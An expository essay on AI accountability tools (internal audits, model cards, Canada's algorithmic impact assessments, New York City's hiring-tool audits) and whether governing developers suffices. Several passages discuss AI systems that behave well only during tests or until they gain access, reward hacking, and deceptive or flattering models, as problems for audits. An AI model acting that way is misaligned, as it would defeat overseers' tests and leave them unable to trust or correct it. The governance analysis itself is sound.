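# Governing AI developers rather than AI behavior: audits, documentation and impact assessments as accountability tools

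## Two things a rule can govern: the developer's conduct and the system's behavior

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) increasingly have to audit their own products before launch, keep records of how they trained a model, or write down in advance whom a system might hurt. These practices are called accountability tools because they make an organization record its decisions, justify them and answer for them.

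In an internal audit, an organization's own staff check whether a product and its development meet declared standards. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a framework for doing this during development. A documentation duty obliges a developer to keep records and sometimes to publish them. One familiar form is the model card, a short sheet of basic facts such as the type of model and the data used to build it. An impact assessment is a structured forecast, written before anyone uses the system, of whom it may affect and how.

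All of these tools apply to developer conduct, meaning what an AI company decides and does about design, testing, staffing, security, training, release and incidents. A rule can also govern system behavior, meaning what the trained system does when it runs, including actions its developer neither intended nor foresaw. For most products the distinction hardly matters, because a machine built to its design works roughly as intended. But engineers train modern AI models on data instead of programming them step by step, so a company may follow its own procedures exactly without fully knowing how its model will behave. Two research communities disagree about how much a rule on conduct can achieve when that happens.

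### AI ethics and AI safety

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worried about machines more capable than people. Safety researchers look for technical guarantees that a system pursues the goals its designers meant and that humans can still oversee it. AI ethics draws on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science, and ethics researchers concentrate on harm that deployed systems already do. When a system goes wrong, a safety researcher tends to suspect a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher looks at the institutions that built the system and the inequalities it reproduces, and so asks for regulation, public participation and someone to hold legally responsible.

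The two groups seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83.1% of co-authorship ties linked people in the same group. The exact percentage is less reliable than the overall pattern, because they left out preprints, where much safety research first appears, and selected papers using hand-made keyword lists and a language model.

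The quarrel became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The Distributed AI Research Institute published a reply (DAIR, 2023) from the team that wrote "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper critical of large language models. The reply objected that the letter dwelt on imaginary digital minds and ignored what companies were already doing to workers, artists and migrants. It stated, "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders."

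The camps overlap more than that exchange suggests. The Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), the main venue of the ethics side, issued its own statement the same year, urging policymakers to use existing auditing and design tools. The signatories included Timnit Gebru of DAIR and Roman Yampolskiy, who has long argued that people will be unable to control a superintelligent machine.

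### Three ways to regulate a food plant

The dispute is easier to follow if we sort rules as Coglianese and Lazer (2003) do in *Management-Based Regulation*, by whether they intervene at the planning, acting or output stage of a firm's work.

A technology-based rule governs what the plant does during production by requiring particular equipment or steps, such as a certain kind of refrigeration. An inspector only has to check that the refrigerator is there. A performance standard sets a measurable result for the output, such as a maximum level of *Salmonella* in the meat, and lets the plant choose how to achieve it. The inspector then needs a laboratory to check compliance.

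Management-based regulation starts at the planning stage. It requires a plant to analyze its own risks, write a plan and follow it, without prescribing the technology or the result. The US Department of Agriculture adopted such a rule for meat and poultry in 1996, called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. The plant draws a flow chart of everything that happens to the food after it arrives and notes the hazards at each stage. It then identifies the critical control points, where it can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. For each point, the plant sets its own limit and states how and how often staff will check it and what they will do when a reading exceeds it, including keeping the affected meat off the market. Inspectors may read the plan and the records. They do not approve the plan beforehand, but they can later find it inadequate.

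The department did this because bacteria in meat are hard to measure. Its inspectors used to judge carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but they cover a limited number of samples, and fresh meat sometimes has to ship before the results come back. Coglianese and Lazer recommend requiring firms to plan when results are hard to measure and the firms differ too much for a rule to prescribe one technology. The department also kept limits for *E. coli* and *Salmonella* rather than relying on plans alone.

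### The same rules for an AI developer

In 2025 Coglianese and Crum, in *Leashes, not guardrails*, applied this scheme to AI. Their example of a prescriptive rule is a provision in the European Union's AI Act on the statistical properties of the data that developers of certain tools may train on. They doubt that such rules will achieve much as the main strategy. A ban on racial variables, for instance, would not stop a model from discriminating by zip code.

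Performance standards work for some uses of AI. A braking system that uses AI can face the same test as any other brake. The required result is much harder to write down for a general-purpose model, because nobody can list all its uses. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating frontier AI (models at or near the highest capability of their time), gives one possible principle, that such systems "should be safe and secure", but this names a result without a way to measure it. The closest equivalent to the meat laboratory is a model evaluation, which tests what a model can do or tends to do.

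The accountability tools fall under management-based regulation. In Coglianese and Crum's version, a developer would document what its system is for, where people use it and how it might fail or do harm, then act on the analysis, check the outcome and revise. The rule could also require outside audits and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the system. Coglianese and Crum concede that firms may produce the paperwork without seriously trying to prevent harm, which is the standard weakness of such regimes.

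AI development also has control points, like those in a food plant. They are decisions, such as starting a training run or releasing a model, at which the developer can still stop a risk.

Laws governing conduct and laws governing behavior can use the same test. A law that orders a developer to evaluate its model and report the score regulates conduct, even though the score describes behavior, while a law that forbids the release of any model above a given score regulates behavior. The comparison with meat is limited because an AI agent goes on acting after its release, whereas a sausage does nothing further once it has left the plant.

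### The case for governing the developer

No single author sets out the whole defense of accountability tools. Reconstructed from several, it has three premises:

1. Algorithms cannot answer for anything; organizations can.
2. The harms that AI systems do trace back to decisions made in organizations.
3. Those decisions remain open to human examination, whatever the model can do.

If all three hold, a rule aimed at the developer's decisions keeps its grip as models improve.

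On premise 1, Raji and colleagues say that algorithms are neither moral nor legal agents, while a company has a governance structure through which others can hold it to account. *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* (2024), a review across several disciplines, finds that algorithms have no legal personality under current law, so accountability falls by default on the people and organizations behind them. Some philosophers and lawyers want to change this. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) collects proposals to treat machines as "quasi-responsible" or grant them legal personhood, and the reply that machines lack the consciousness that responsibility would require. The defense is compatible with any proposal under which people and machines share responsibility, and would be undermined only if the machine's liability replaced the company's.

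Premise 2 has the most historical support. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) review disasters such as Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and conclude that people typically knew of the hazards beforehand but failed to act, for social, political or economic reasons. Some staff at NASA and its contractors, for example, knew how the shuttle's rubber seals could fail. Their AI example is a model that American health providers used to select patients for extra care. Its developers chose past medical spending as a proxy for how ill a patient was, a choice that a colleague could have questioned. Because less is spent on Black patients than on others with equivalent conditions, the model underestimated their needs.

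The example also shows a weakness in premise 2. According to Kroll and colleagues, those developers were explicitly concerned about bias and still missed the problem. The premise is also trivially true in one sense, since every AI system exists because somebody decided to build it. It is useful only if it points to a specific decision that someone could realistically have made differently. Safety science does not always identify such a decision because, as Kroll and colleagues stress, many accidents have no single root cause and happen while every part works as intended.

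In support of premise 3, the FAccT statement refers to research on systems "of all levels of complexity and capability", and Kroll and colleagues hold that AI safety is a matter of organization, culture and economics whatever the technical components. They are partly right, since the minutes of a release meeting are no harder to read when the model is more capable. But the premise holds only if people keep making the decisions, and fewer human decisions remain to examine as developers hand more of their research and security work to models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) observed that frontier developers were trying to automate large parts of their own research, and they imagine a misaligned model that trains its successors or oversees the company's security.

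Kroll and colleagues accept all three premises but still think poorly of the tools now in use. They count model-focused audits and documentation among "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", because nobody has shown how these lead to safe outcomes. Andrew Smart of Google co-authored both this criticism and the 2020 audit framework.

### The objection

Critics worried about dangerous behavior can accept most of this and still deny that it is enough. Diligent conduct does not guarantee a safe system when nobody knows which procedures produce one. A developer might write an honest impact assessment, staff its audit team well and follow its plan in every detail, and still train a system that deceives its users.

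The food plant can set a sensible limit at a cooking step because microbiologists know what temperature kills *Salmonella*. Coglianese and Lazer base their analysis on the explicit assumption that a firm can generally work out how to reach the public goal more easily than the government can. That may well be true for frontier AI, but developers may know more than the regulator and still not know enough to set comparable limits.

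Ball and Ramakrishnan favor regulating the company, but they provide some of the best support for this objection. They argue that dangerous properties would probably arise during training, when a model's capabilities and tendencies are hardest to determine. They add that researchers disagree about how to measure such properties and which ones should cause alarm. Coglianese and Crum raise the same difficulty by comparing an AI tool to a dog and the firm to its owner. Overseeing the owner addresses cases where the dog bites because it was trained to or was trained badly. But they also allow that a dog may refuse its owner's orders, as an AI tool might defy the goals of both the firm and the regulator. For tools with a bad record, they propose closer monitoring, fuller disclosure of test results and perhaps official approval of the firm's plan, all of which still work through the firm.

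Defenders can fairly answer that ignorance is a reason to make firms investigate. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the chief task of frontier regulation, at least for now, is to reduce uncertainty about the risks. The objection also weakens the case for regulating system behavior, because a regulator cannot enforce a limit on behavior that nobody can measure. Someone who fully accepts the objection will probably end up asking developers not to train the system at all, as the 2023 letter did when it called for a six-month pause, but a decision not to train is also developer conduct. People still dispute whether those at a control point know enough to decide well, and whether anyone can make them do so.

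### Three questions for every case

Asking the same questions about each of ten cases can test both positions. The cases range from industrial disasters before 2020 and the 2020 audit framework to the incidents and laws of 2026.

1. *Would a different human decision have prevented the harm?* This is premise 2 in its useful form. The answer has to name the decision.
2. *Could the decision-makers have known enough about the system?* The objection stands or falls here. "Could have known" includes whatever the tests available at the time would have revealed, had anyone run them.
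3. *Could anyone make them decide differently?* Premise 1 says that organizations can answer for what they do, which leaves open whether they have to.

The last question rests on the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, summarized in *Wer ist schuld, wenn Algorithmen irren?* (2022), a German paper on automated decisions in organizations. Accountability needs an actor, a forum to which the actor must explain itself, a relationship between the two, agreed content, and possible consequences. An internal audit whose readers cannot delay a launch has an actor and content, but no consequences. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) raises the related worry that developers who expect neither prison nor fines for their systems' decisions lose an incentive to be careful.

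Coglianese and Crum discuss a 2018 crash in which a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a dark road in Arizona. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but could not settle whether she was a pedestrian, a bicyclist or something else, and the person at the wheel was allegedly watching television on her phone. Coglianese and Crum think an outside review of the company's plan might have prompted more testing at night, which could have averted the crash. The company could probably have learned enough from such tests, since driving test cars in the dark requires no new science. It is less clear whether anyone could have made the company run them. Coglianese and Crum want the law to require such outside reviews, and it was the test driver who later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

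## The internal audit framework written by Google and Partnership on AI researchers in 2020

The company whose car crashed in Arizona could have run the nighttime tests itself. Deborah Raji and colleagues proposed a way to make such self-examination routine in AI development. A dedicated team of employees would audit each product before launch, while the company can still change or drop it. Raji was a fellow at Partnership on AI, a research organization whose partners include Google, and the other eight authors worked at Google.

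Employees can see training data and unfinished models, which companies protect as trade secrets. Outside auditors can usually only send inputs to a finished product and study the outputs, and by then the product may already have harmed people.

An audit also needs a standard to check against. No general standard for AI existed in 2020, so Raji and colleagues used the ethical principles that companies publish about themselves, while acknowledging that critics find these vague. This made the framework easy to adopt, but a company with undemanding principles can pass the audit easily.

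### The five stages

| Stage | Who writes what | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The product team supplies its requirements and confirms the principles it accepts. The auditors write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment. | Which harms to look for |
| Mapping | The auditors chart who worked on the system and interview them. | Which risks to test first |
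| Artifact collection | The product team hands over its design documents, model cards and datasheets. The auditors check them against a list. | Whether the records are complete enough to continue |
| Testing | The auditors try to make the system fail and chart the risks they find. | How serious each risk is |
| Reflection | Auditors and engineers draw up a plan for repairs. The auditors write the final report. | Whether to release, change or abandon the product |

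The interviews matter because engineers make many small choices that are each sensible in context but can cause trouble in combination. An auditor may discover the combination only by asking several teams what they did. The chart of participants also lets the company later trace a decision to a person.

Model cards and datasheets are the main written evidence about the technology itself. A model card describes the model's intended uses, the assumptions behind it and its performance for different groups of people. A datasheet describes how a dataset was collected, whether anyone reviewed the collection for ethical problems, and whether the data concerns people. These documents can help an auditor notice that a product team plans to use a model for something its makers never tested. However, the product team normally writes them, so the auditor starts from the team's own account of its work.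 When documents are missing, auditors can sometimes require the team to produce them, and otherwise may have to write them themselves.

### The photo booth and the child abuse screening tool

Raji and colleagues illustrate the stages with a fictional consultancy, Company X, which audits two products it is developing for clients. One is a photo booth that takes a picture when a model detects a smile. The other is a screening tool for child abuse, similar to tools that real agencies have tried.

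At first, the worst outcome anyone expects from the photo booth is a disappointed customer. During mapping, the auditors find that the camera may never trigger for people with autism or people from cultures with different smiling habits. The datasheet then shows that 77.8% of the faces in the underlying image collection belong to people aged 45 or younger, and the model performs worse in tests for underrepresented groups. Company X can respond by retraining the model on more varied faces, leaving the automatic trigger off until a customer turns it on, telling customers how the booth stores their pictures, and no longer treating a smile as evidence of happiness. The company can approve the product once it has met such conditions.

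A false alarm by the child abuse tool may separate a family that could have recovered, and a missed case may leave a child injured or dead. The auditors run the model on varied profiles to test whether it has learned to associate abuse with race or poverty. Company X may eventually stall or cancel the project because it doubts that the use is ethical and that its team can make the necessary fixes.

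Each ending depends on a decision that someone at Company X could realistically make, either to retrain a model or to turn a client away. The people deciding could also know enough to choose, since the evidence came from a datasheet, fairly ordinary tests and published research on similar tools. The example is much weaker on whether anyone could make them act. The auditors present their findings to the company's leaders but can't stop the project themselves, and a client whom Company X refuses might simply hire another consultancy. Raji and colleagues also don't address how a company should choose which products to audit, so a reluctant manager could avoid the process by never asking for an audit.

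### Failures that someone can list beforehand

The audit relies heavily on failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a standard engineering technique in fields such as aerospace and medical devices. Analysts first collect known problems with similar technology from published research, technical records and interviews with designers. They use these to list how the new product could fail and the consequences of each failure. Then they try to remove the cause or prepare a response. As far as Raji and colleagues knew, nobody had yet applied the method to ethical risks in large commercial AI systems.

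Under the framework, auditors start a list of possible failures during mapping, use it to choose tests, and revise it when the results come in. They rate each risk high, medium or low by combining its likelihood with its severity. They estimate likelihood from the system's behavior in adversarial testing, and severity from the earlier impact assessment and interviews.

Auditors who choose their tests from a list of known failures will find unlisted ones mainly by luck. Raji and colleagues try to find more of them by adding open-ended "what if" questions, bringing outside experts and members of marginalized groups into the review, and testing aggressively enough to reveal unexpected failures. They also acknowledge the criticism that governance based only on risk failed to anticipate the 2008 financial crisis.

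Chatbots are a more recent example. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that AI companions and "AI psychosis", a harm they connect with flattering chatbots, surprised most observers. Many of those observers had expected AI to manipulate elections, which has not happened on the scale they predicted. A well-informed FMEA from a few years earlier might have ranked election manipulation near the top and left out companions.

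Deception causes a different problem. An auditor can easily list "the model behaves well only during tests" as a failure mode, but must then estimate how likely it is. The method bases these estimates on tests, which a model with this fault would pass. A smile detector can't recognize an audit, but for a system capable enough to do so, the FMEA would need evidence other than the model's observed behavior.

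### Small risks over many uses

Raji and colleagues warn against dismissing a failure on the list because it seems too rare to worry about. They cite the Borel–Cantelli lemmas, two results in probability theory about what happens when small chances add up.

If a product fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and the uses are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *n* uses is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a one-in-a-million failure, this is about 63% after a million uses and 95% after three million. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 essay by a group that forecasts AI progress, puts ChatGPT's traffic at a few hundred million conversations a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-million fault would occur hundreds of times daily.

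The lemmas concern the sum of these small probabilities. If the sum grows without limit and the events are independent, failure is certain in the long run. If the sum is finite, failures eventually stop. Suppose a product initially fails about once per million uses, and engineers halve that rate after every million uses. The expected number of failures is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, which never exceeds 2, and the chance of at least one failure levels off at about 86%. This is a good reason to keep auditing a product after launch, since a single inspection does nothing to lower the failure rate later.

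The calculation is less reliable for AI than for machine parts for two reasons. First, it assumes that failures are independent, but all copies of a model share the same flaws. In the extreme case, a million copies either all work or all fail, so the chance of any failure stays at one in a million, but the failure is a million times larger. Second, it requires knowing the probability of failure, *p*, and a test with 10,000 trials would miss a one-in-a-million failure 99% of the time.

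### Auditors on the company's payroll

Raji and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness of their proposal, that internal auditors share an interest with the people they audit. They warn that an audit can turn into reputation management, but offer little to prevent this beyond asking auditors to be mindful of their own and the company's biases. They add that where internal audits control risk well, as in the food, chemical and pharmaceutical industries, the audits are one part of a wider system of required checks.

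The framework borrows practices from industries where law and regulators also contribute to safety. Its final file of documents is modeled on the medical device industry's design history file, but US federal law requires device makers to follow auditable design procedures. Commercial aviation, which the paper cites for its excellent safety record, has regulators as well as checklists, and still had the Boeing 737 MAX accidents. A company that adopted the AI framework in 2020 did so by choice and could abandon it when an audit became inconvenient.

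Two interview studies indicate how people in such jobs fare. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people at 19 organizations in late 2019, shortly before the audit framework appeared. Fourteen worked on responsible AI without a team, and eleven did so on top of their official jobs. Most said their employers acted only under outside pressure, especially from the press. Some therefore brought up reputation in meetings by asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organization, found out.

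Volunteers did succeed in several companies. They investigated a model for bias before its release, and their results led management to set up a full-time team. Rakova and colleagues also held a workshop at which 13 small groups discussed a typical AI company. Several groups wanted employees, oversight committees and board members to have the power to veto AI projects without being overruled, a power that Company X's auditors lack.

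In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues reported similar complaints. Andrew Smart also co-authored this study. They conducted 25 interviews, mostly with current or former responsible-AI staff, and spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars. Colleagues were usually friendly to the ethics staff, but product managers controlled the time and money, and leaders set launch dates with investors in mind. Teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained the model. When an ethics worker recommended a fairness test, engineers asked whether they had to reach 80% or 85%, and often nobody could tell them. The 2020 framework had not answered that question either.

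Frequent reorganizations made matters worse, because the staff relied on personal relationships for influence they did not officially have. One intern had three bosses in three months. A director at another large company said he had never needed to consult its fairness team, although academics had repeatedly criticized his part of the business for racial bias. Still, staff got products changed, especially when they joined a project early or presented fairness as part of product quality.

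Ali and colleagues interpret all this as decoupling, in which an organization adopts a policy, and may even follow it, with little effect on the outcome the policy is meant to achieve. They also cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors reported making recommendations that nobody carried out.

Neither interview study shows how often internal audits prevent harm. Rakova's team found its interviewees through personal referrals. Ali's team started from a list of relevant professionals and added referrals later, and many of the more than 150 people it approached declined, some because of confidentiality agreements. But the two groups of interviewees agree on the main point, that staff who find a problem usually have to persuade someone else to fix it. On the third question, whether anyone could make the decision-makers decide differently, this evidence is discouraging for audits that depend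 on the company's goodwill.

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the framework, left Google in disputed circumstances within about a year of its publication. In November 2020 managers asked Gebru to withdraw the "Stochastic Parrots" paper or remove the names of its Google authors. Google said the paper ignored relevant research and fell short of the company's standard for publication. Gebru set conditions for staying and said that if Google didn't meet them, she would arrange a date to leave. In early December Google accepted this as a resignation with immediate effect, but Gebru says the company fired her. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential files outside the company. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and to speak up about Gebru's firing.

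Neither dispute concerned a product audit, so they are poor evidence of how Google treated audit findings. But they probably affected auditors. Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed mentioned Gebru as proof of the risk that staff from marginalized backgrounds take, and an auditor who fears for her job may soften a report, whichever account of the disputes is correct.

### Accidents that investigators blamed on organizations

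Later work has made a broader case for governing developers. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) takes three problems from an influential 2016 paper on accidents in machine learning and compares them with real cases to see whether the technical vocabulary of AI safety captured what had gone wrong.

One problem is safe exploration, meaning how to keep a system from doing harm while it learns. Raji and Dobbe discuss the 2018 Arizona crash, for which US accident investigators blamed an "inadequate safety culture". The investigators found that the company could review its test drivers' behavior afterwards but rarely did so. Raji and Dobbe also discuss a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016. The car's software did not distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky, and monitoring the driver's hands on the wheel did not keep him engaged. Both companies were in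 effect testing their products on public roads and expected the software to make mistakes, so safety depended heavily on their arrangements for catching those mistakes.

Another problem is the side effects of pursuing an objective. Netflix ran a contest to improve its film recommendations using customers' viewing records, and canceled a planned sequel after a privacy lawsuit. US law protects such records unusually well. Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have canceled the sequel without this legal pressure, and they point out that worries about screen addiction, which carry less legal risk, have hardly changed corporate decisions. This case is more informative than the crashes about who can make a company change its decisions.

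Raji and Dobbe's third problem is oversight when proper checks are rare or expensive. A Texas cancer center spent $62 million on an advisory tool based on IBM's Watson. Privacy law prevented the tool from using patient records, so it drew on medical guidelines and published studies, and its advice was often too general to help doctors. Raji and Dobbe also say it could not adapt when a new cancer drug was approved based on results from only 55 patients. They give this as a reason the program closed, but the article they cite for the closure appeared in 2017, and they date the drug to 2018.

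Raji and Dobbe conclude that investigators hardly ever attribute such failures to a technical malfunction alone. A safety researcher can accept these findings and still question how far they extend. In each case, the people in charge had a fair idea of how the software might fail, and a driver, doctor or court could in principle limit the damage. Nobody can assume the same of a system whose developer has yet to discover its capabilities. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, complained that many proposed policies don't address the technical and strategic realities of creating powerful AI safely. If the danger can arise while a company is still creating the system, an audit that ends with a launch decision comes too late.

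Dobbe (2025) continued the argument in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, which responds to the International AI Safety Report, a review by an international panel of experts, from the standpoint of system safety. System safety is an engineering tradition for studying accidents in the whole arrangement of machines, operators and institutions. This approach could accommodate Korzekwa's complaint by treating the training run as part of the system and placing a control point before it. Raji and colleagues' five stages would then have to begin earlier, with an audit of the plan to train.

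### Whether safety is a property of the model

Narayanan and Kapoor went further in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology in March 2024. They argue that nobody can judge whether a model is safe without specifying who is using it and where. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone to trick them into visiting a harmful website. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The harmful part is on the website, which the model is never shown, so a developer could prevent this use only by making the model refuse to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend stopping the attack later, with email scanners and lists of blocked sites.

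This is a good argument against a performance standard that certifies a model as impossible to misuse. It supports the accountability tools less directly, because the people who run email filters mostly don't train models. Narayanan and Kapoor want companies that host models to monitor and report misuse. But they want outsiders to search for dangerous capabilities, because they argue that a developer that discovers its model can help hackers, and cannot fix this, would have been better off not knowing. The same incentive would discourage a company's internal auditors from looking too hard.

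In the essay, they focus mainly on misuse, and they think the argument applies "less strongly" to accidents and to reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well. They allow exceptions even for misuse, such as sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to produce in any context. Cullen (2024), whose position on misuse is close to theirs, replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements in either direction do not help.

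They differ on systems that act against their developers' wishes. Narayanan and Kapoor extended the argument to this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They consider catastrophic misalignment, meaning disaster caused by an AI system acting against its developer's or user's intent, the most speculative risk they discuss. They expect that a system will have to work reliably on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. For example, if a robot stole paperclips because someone had told it to fetch them quickly, its developers would redesign it long before it controlled anything valuable. They acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard this as an engineering problem that developers can handle through testing, better tools for examining a model's internals, and more defenses outside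 the model.

The robot example works because the robot's fault is visible at the first attempt. A system that behaved well until it had enough access would pass every minor task, so a longer trial period would mostly increase people's confidence in it. AI Futures Project focus their reply on this problem. They agree that auditing and monitoring are valuable while AI systems remain near human ability, and could buy time. But they doubt that these controls would hold against a much more capable system with hostile aims, so in their view context does not make a model safe if the model itself is the adversary. They compare the problem to that of an intelligence agency, which may have excellent computer security but still has to find out whether its own employees are working for the enemy.

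*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a forum post, similarly rejects the idea that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs, though its author thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right anyway. In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* still treated whether AI is normal as the fundamental question.

The espionage comparison depends on a forecast about future systems, which people who expect slower progress can reasonably reject. AI Futures Project also makes an objection that needs no forecast, which is that Narayanan and Kapoor take their examples of caution from hospitals and courts, whereas the most aggressive companies determine how fast AI spreads. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" after what the group describes as an untested update. If that description is correct, Raji and colleagues'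 testing stage might have caught this kind of failure, and people chose to skip the test. But voluntary audits will tend to miss the companies that need them most.

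## Impact assessments in Canada's government and audits under New York City's hiring law

A government can reach reluctant organizations by making the tools compulsory. Canada's federal government requires impact assessments from its own departments under a directive that took effect in 2019, and New York City requires audits of hiring software under a law it began to enforce in 2023. Both duties fall on the organization that uses a system, which has often bought it from another company and may know much less about it than the developer does.

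### How Canada scores a system

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a senior official in charge of a program to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before a system goes into use. The directive covers any technology, including simple rule-based software as well as machine learning, that makes or supports an administrative decision about a person or business, such as whether someone receives a benefit or may enter the country.

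The assessment is an online questionnaire. The current version, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk answers can add up to 169 points, including up to 55 for questions about data and up to 52 for questions about effects on people. The mitigation answers, which cover topics such as consultation, privacy and appeals, can add up to 77 points. A department that gets at least 80% of these has its risk score reduced by 15%. The final score, as a percentage, determines the impact level.

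Suppose a project has 90 risk points, which is 53% of the maximum and puts it at Level III. With 61 mitigation points it stays there. With 62 it passes the 80% mark, its score drops to 76.5, or 45%, and it moves down to Level II. That one point changes what the department has to do, as the main requirements before the latest amendments, in June 2025, show:

| Level | Score | Expert review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
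|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (little or no impact) | 0–25% | None | System may decide alone | None |
| II (moderate) | 26–50% | At least one expert | System may decide alone | None |
| III (high) | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human | Head of the department |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | At least two experts | A human | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

From Level II upward, departments must also tell people that they are using automation and explain refusals to the people affected. A system for prioritizing work on benefit claims scored 30 points in one of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* and was rated Level I, so it needed neither a notice to claimants nor an expert review.

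At Levels III and IV, someone above the project team can refuse permission to launch, whereas the auditors in the 2020 framework had nobody with that power to back them. But the department fills in the questionnaire itself, and the instructions tell it to choose the lowest-scoring option whenever it does not know an answer. This denies the department mitigation credit for safeguards it cannot confirm, but it also means that a department that knows little about the software it bought may get a lower risk score than one that investigated. The rule is therefore poorly suited to systems that are dangerous mainly because nobody understands them yet.

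### Late assessments and few consequences

*Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, reported that departments had published only five impact assessments since April 2019, some of them after the system was already in use. The three worked on the secretariat's own policy team, but their report did not represent the government's official view.

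They offered some innocent explanations. The directive applied only to systems developed or bought after April 2020, the pandemic had diverted staff, and some departments may not have known about the rules. The federal IT agency had counted more than 300 AI projects in 2019–20, but many of these probably made no decisions about anyone outside government, so the two figures don't give a compliance rate. It is more telling that the secretariat had never disciplined anyone under the directive, although penalties were available.

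The directive did not then specify when departments had to publish, but the government later amended it to require publication before launch. In its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the secretariat proposed that a senior official sign a report confirming compliance, that the secretariat publish a yearly summary of these reports, and that departments document and correct system failures. Five years after the directive took effect, the secretariat was still looking for a way to verify that departments followed it. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* credits the June 2025 amendments with strengthening senior-level accountability, testing and monitoring.

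### ArriveCAN's quarantine notices

During the COVID-19 pandemic, travelers to Canada had to submit their vaccination details through an app called ArriveCAN. According to the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal*, the app's impact assessment was released on October 27, 2021. That was about a year and a half after the app was introduced, a delay that a witness complained about to members of parliament, according to testimony published on openparliament.ca.

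The assessment put ArriveCAN at Level II. One reason was that a border officer would inspect any proof of vaccination that the app failed to recognize, so a mistake would be brief and reversible.

In June 2022 the border agency released a new version of the ArriveCAN app with a defect. If someone using an Apple device saved a form and came back to it, the app could leave a hidden field at a default setting that required the traveler to quarantine. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Erroneous quarantine notifications from ArriveCAN* (2023) found that about 10,200 people were wrongly told to quarantine and threatened with fines of up to $5,000. Border officers did not correct the error because they used a separate program that did not display the field and showed these travelers as vaccinated and exempt.

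The agency had run more than 1,800 test cases on the new version and another 2,700 to check that older functions still worked. It argued that no one can find every bug before a release. The commissioner agreed, but replied that the agency had not shown that returning to a saved form was unusual. The agency also already knew about this kind of harm. Since at least April, its contact page had included a form for vaccinated travelers whom the app had wrongly told to quarantine.

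The agency could therefore have prevented the harm by testing saved forms, or by designing the system to send a quarantine notice only after an officer had confirmed it. It could have known enough to do either. Making the agency act was much harder, even afterwards. The commissioner found a breach of the Privacy Act and recommended correcting the false records. The agency refused, then reported that it had corrected them on the day the commissioner's report went to Parliament, in May 2023.

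ArriveCAN's defect was an ordinary programming error, so the case offers little evidence about how trained models misbehave, but better evidence about the assessment. The human check that justified the low rating covered a failure to recognize a vaccination record, but not a false notice sent after the officer had finished. The directive requires a department to update its assessment when a system's functions change, and the witness said the department had not done so despite many updates to the system. A fresh assessment might have exposed the gap if someone had traced how a notice was sent instead of copying the earlier answer about border officers.

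### New York City's audit requirement

Local Law 144 of 2021 covers software that scores, classifies or recommends job applicants, or employees seeking promotion. An employer or employment agency may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The tool's vendor can commission the audit and share it with customers, but the employer remains responsible for having one. The auditor must not have helped build or use the tool and must have no financial stake in the employer or vendor. They may pay the auditor for the audit, although experimental evidence from pollution control suggests that it matters who pays.

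The auditor mainly calculates an impact ratio for each group, which is the share of its applicants selected divided by the share selected in the group with the highest share. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group scoring above the median. The calculation covers sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of them, but not age or disability.

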